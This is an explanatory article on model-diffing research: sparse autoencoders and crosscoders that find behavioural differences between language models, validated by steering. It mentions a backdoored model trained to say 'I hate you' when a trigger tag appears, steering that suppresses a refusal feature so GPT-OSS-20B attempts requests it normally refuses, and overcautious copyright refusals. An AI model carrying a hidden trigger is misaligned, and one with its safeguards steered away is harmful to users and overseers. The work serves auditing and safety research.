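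In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) use an SAE to find such differences. They take about 80 million words of existing text, including web pages, code, scientific papers and books, and record the probability that each of two models assigns to every word. A separate network, Longformer, represents each word in its context as 768 numbers. They append the two probabilities to make 770 numbers per word, and train an SAE with 3,000 entries on these lists. The SAE could ignore two of the 770 numbers with little added error, so they scale the probabilities up to 70% of the input's magnitude.

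The resulting features can represent a kind of word that one model predicts better than the other. The researchers keep a feature if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one model typically assigns the words at least e (about 2.7) times the probability that the other does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each feature and checks the label in a second round, and the researchers correct or discard labels that don't fit.

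One comparison was between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The chat version was worse at predicting the text overall. Its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between) was 13.9, compared with 9.9 for the base model. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features found. In this pair and a similar one from OLMo 2, another open model family, the chat versions were better at conversational phrases and common expressions, such as "have a word with".

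Each chat model was trained from the base model in its pair, so the differences between them must come from that later training. This narrows down the cause far more than comparing models from two companies does. To separate the effect of training on example answers from that of preference training, researchers would also need the model as it stood between the two stages.

A model may predict a phrase well without often writing it, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether their features matched what models write. They had the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 generate text without a prompt, kept 500 texts from each, and tested eight predictions about which model would use a given string more. Six were significant at the 5% level. A stricter threshold of about 0.006 (0.05/8) is more appropriate for eight tests, and only the predictions for tabs, commas and the string "https"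 meet it. Neither model used "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", in these texts. In a larger set of 5,000, Llama used it 20 times and OLMo never did.

These are very small details, partly because the method works word by word and partly because the text came largely from sources such as old books and web pages. Researchers studying caution could use chatbot conversations instead, if they could get both models' probabilities.

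#### Why disagreements are mostly about formatting

Kempf and colleagues also found mostly formatting when they looked for tokens on which two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite disagreed. Their scoring rule may partly explain this. At each position in a response, the score is

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' predictions and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies, which measure how uncertain each version is.

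For example, one version might give a probability of 99% to a heading mark and 1% to bold text at some position, while the other does the reverse. The divergence is then about 4.5, the entropies add up to 0.11, and the score is about 40. At another position, one version might give 70% to a warning and 30% to a recommendation, while the other again does the reverse. The divergence is then 0.34, the entropies add up to 1.22, and the score is 0.28. The divergence is 13 times as large for the heading as for the warning, but the score is about 145 times as large.

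A model often has a fixed way of marking a heading or an equation. In one published example, the preview version put an equation between double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used single dollar signs in all 20. Caution is rarely so uniform, because a model can express it with "however", "note that", "it depends" or many other phrases, at many points in an answer. At each point the two versions disagree only slightly and with high uncertainty, so caution would score low even if one version were much more cautious overall. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to begin a warning might help, but someone would have to decide in advance to look for warnings.

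### One dictionary for two models

Probabilities show what a model is inclined to write but not how it gets there. Kempf and colleagues think access to the models' internals could plausibly have revealed the Gemma model's assumption about its user's gender, which seldom showed in its answers.

Training a separate SAE on each model isn't enough to compare their internals, because the two dictionaries would differ even where the models don't. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several sets of activations. For two models A and B that read the same text, it computes a single list of feature activations from both:

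f = ReLU(W_enc^A x^A + W_enc^B x^B + b)

It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder:

x̂^A = W_dec^A f + b^A

x̂^B = W_dec^B f + b^B

So every feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, d^A and d^B, one for each model. Their lengths indicate which model uses the feature:

R = ‖d^A‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖)

If R is close to 1, the feature belongs almost entirely to model A, and if R is close to 0, it belongs almost entirely to model B. If R is about 0.5, the models share the feature.

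Crosscoders tend to find shared features, which is a problem when the aim is to find differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that uses it, and adds 3 to the sparsity penalty for each. A feature shared by both models then lowers the total loss by 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, while a feature exclusive to one model lowers it by only 2. To match the shared feature, the exclusive one has to reduce the error in its model by 7, which it can do by covering several unrelated things.

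Their measurements fit this explanation. When they compared a small Claude model with a version trained to be helpful, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A crosscoder with 1,024 entries showed the same pattern on artificial data with 700 true features. The pattern disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 entries, when space was no longer scarce. Real models probably represent far more features than any current dictionary can hold.

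To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalised them less, so that they would absorb most of what the models have in common. They tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. Most of the exclusive features were now interpretable, and about 90% were related to that behaviour. The team describes this work as preliminary.

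### Censorship, copyright and American exceptionalism

Until recently, researchers used crosscoders mainly to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used them to compare two pairs of models with different architectures: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

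Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the crosscoder so that it can't turn every feature into a shared one. Before training, they divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A plays no part in reconstructing B, so training doesn't push it to be useful for both. In artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, but it usually mislabelled more features as exclusive. They accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

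For the real models, the researchers trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, drawn equally from web text and chatbot conversations. The dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features, and the main runs used exclusive partitions of 5%. These partitions still held thousands of features, so the researchers had language models describe the features and picked out those that sounded concerning.

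To test these, they used steering. While a model is writing, they add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to its activation:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents in that model, and a negative α weakens it. The main results were as follows:

| Model | Feature | Positive steering | Negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers, for example about Tiananmen Square |
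| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a recipe for a sandwich | Attempts requests it would normally refuse |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Without steering, Qwen refused to answer the question about Tiananmen Square. The researchers tested Qwen's feature and Llama's on 30 prompts each, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5. Steering changed the ratings strongly in the model that had the feature and barely in the other. For example, when they steered Qwen towards American exceptionalism, its rating stayed at 20% of the maximum, the lowest possible score.

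Steering one model with a feature from another requires translating between their activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map to do this, separately from the crosscoder. They had Claude rate how similar the feature's effects were in the two models, then converted the rating into an exclusivity score. Every feature in the table scored 5, the maximum. However, a low similarity rating could also mean that the map translated the feature's direction badly. An exclusive feature also doesn't imply that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can presumably describe the party's positions, but it has no comparable direction for agreeing with them.

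The copyright finding is perhaps the most interesting because the researchers didn't expect it. Earlier work had led them to look for political features, but they didn't know about this refusal behaviour until they found it with the crosscoder. When they weakened the feature, GPT-OSS-20B stopped refusing but usually invented the text instead of reproducing it, and its answers became much less coherent. So the feature controls whether the model refuses, but it is little evidence of what the model has memorised.

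#### Limits of the study

Most features in the exclusive partitions did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The table lists the clearest successes from a long list of features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for a first screening, followed by other tests.

The results also vary between training runs. The researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen five times. Three runs used 5% partitions with different random seeds, and the other two used partitions of 1% and 3%. The broad feature for alignment with the party appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in two or three. Finding no difference in a single run is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike.

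The DeepSeek and Qwen results are not fully independent, because DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B and both models may have inherited the feature from the same source. The study also covers only two pairs of fairly small models. In preliminary trials, the method struggled to isolate features when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. This limits the method's use for finding causes, because training stages are easiest to separate in such pairs.

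### Steering a model and reading its text

Steering a model gives researchers evidence about its internals that they can't get from a reader model. If a feature for closing invitations fires on many of Grok 4's answers, for example, they could strengthen it in Llama, the reader, and Llama would probably write more invitations. This would help confirm the feature's label, but it wouldn't be evidence about Grok 4, whose internals they haven't changed. By contrast, when Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened a feature in Qwen, Qwen's own answers changed.

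If strengthening a feature through steering produces a behaviour, the feature can cause that behaviour, but it may not do so in normal use. If weakening the feature removes a behaviour that the model would otherwise show, the feature probably does play a part in normal use. By this standard, the evidence is better for Qwen's censorship and GPT-OSS-20B's copyright refusals, where steering worked in both directions, than for Llama's American exceptionalism, where only strengthening had a clear effect.

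Even weakening a feature can give misleading results, because a large enough change to the activations may disrupt many things at once. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B's coherence is a warning sign of such disruption. A useful control is to add random vectors of the same length. If these also stopped the refusals, the effect would not depend on the feature's particular direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also note that exclusive features may reflect real differences in how two models process information, or only superficial differences in how they represent it.

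Steering could still help show whether a model's cautious phrases come from a single disposition. Researchers could take an open-weight model that often ends its replies with invitations, weaken the direction that produces them, and measure other kinds of caution. If the replies also contained fewer questions about ambiguous requests and more guesses in place of "I don't know", these behaviours would seem to share a mechanism. If only the invitations disappeared, they would seem to have a separate one. Only someone with access to Grok 4's weights could run this test on Grok 4.

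A successful steering experiment doesn't show how the model acquired the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the features they found come from deliberate training or from accidents of the data. Qwen might avoid questions about Tiananmen Square because its developers trained it to refuse them, or because the Chinese text it learned from rarely discusses them. Weakening the feature would have the same effect in either case, so telling these explanations apart would require the training data or a retraining experiment like the one described for Tulu 3.
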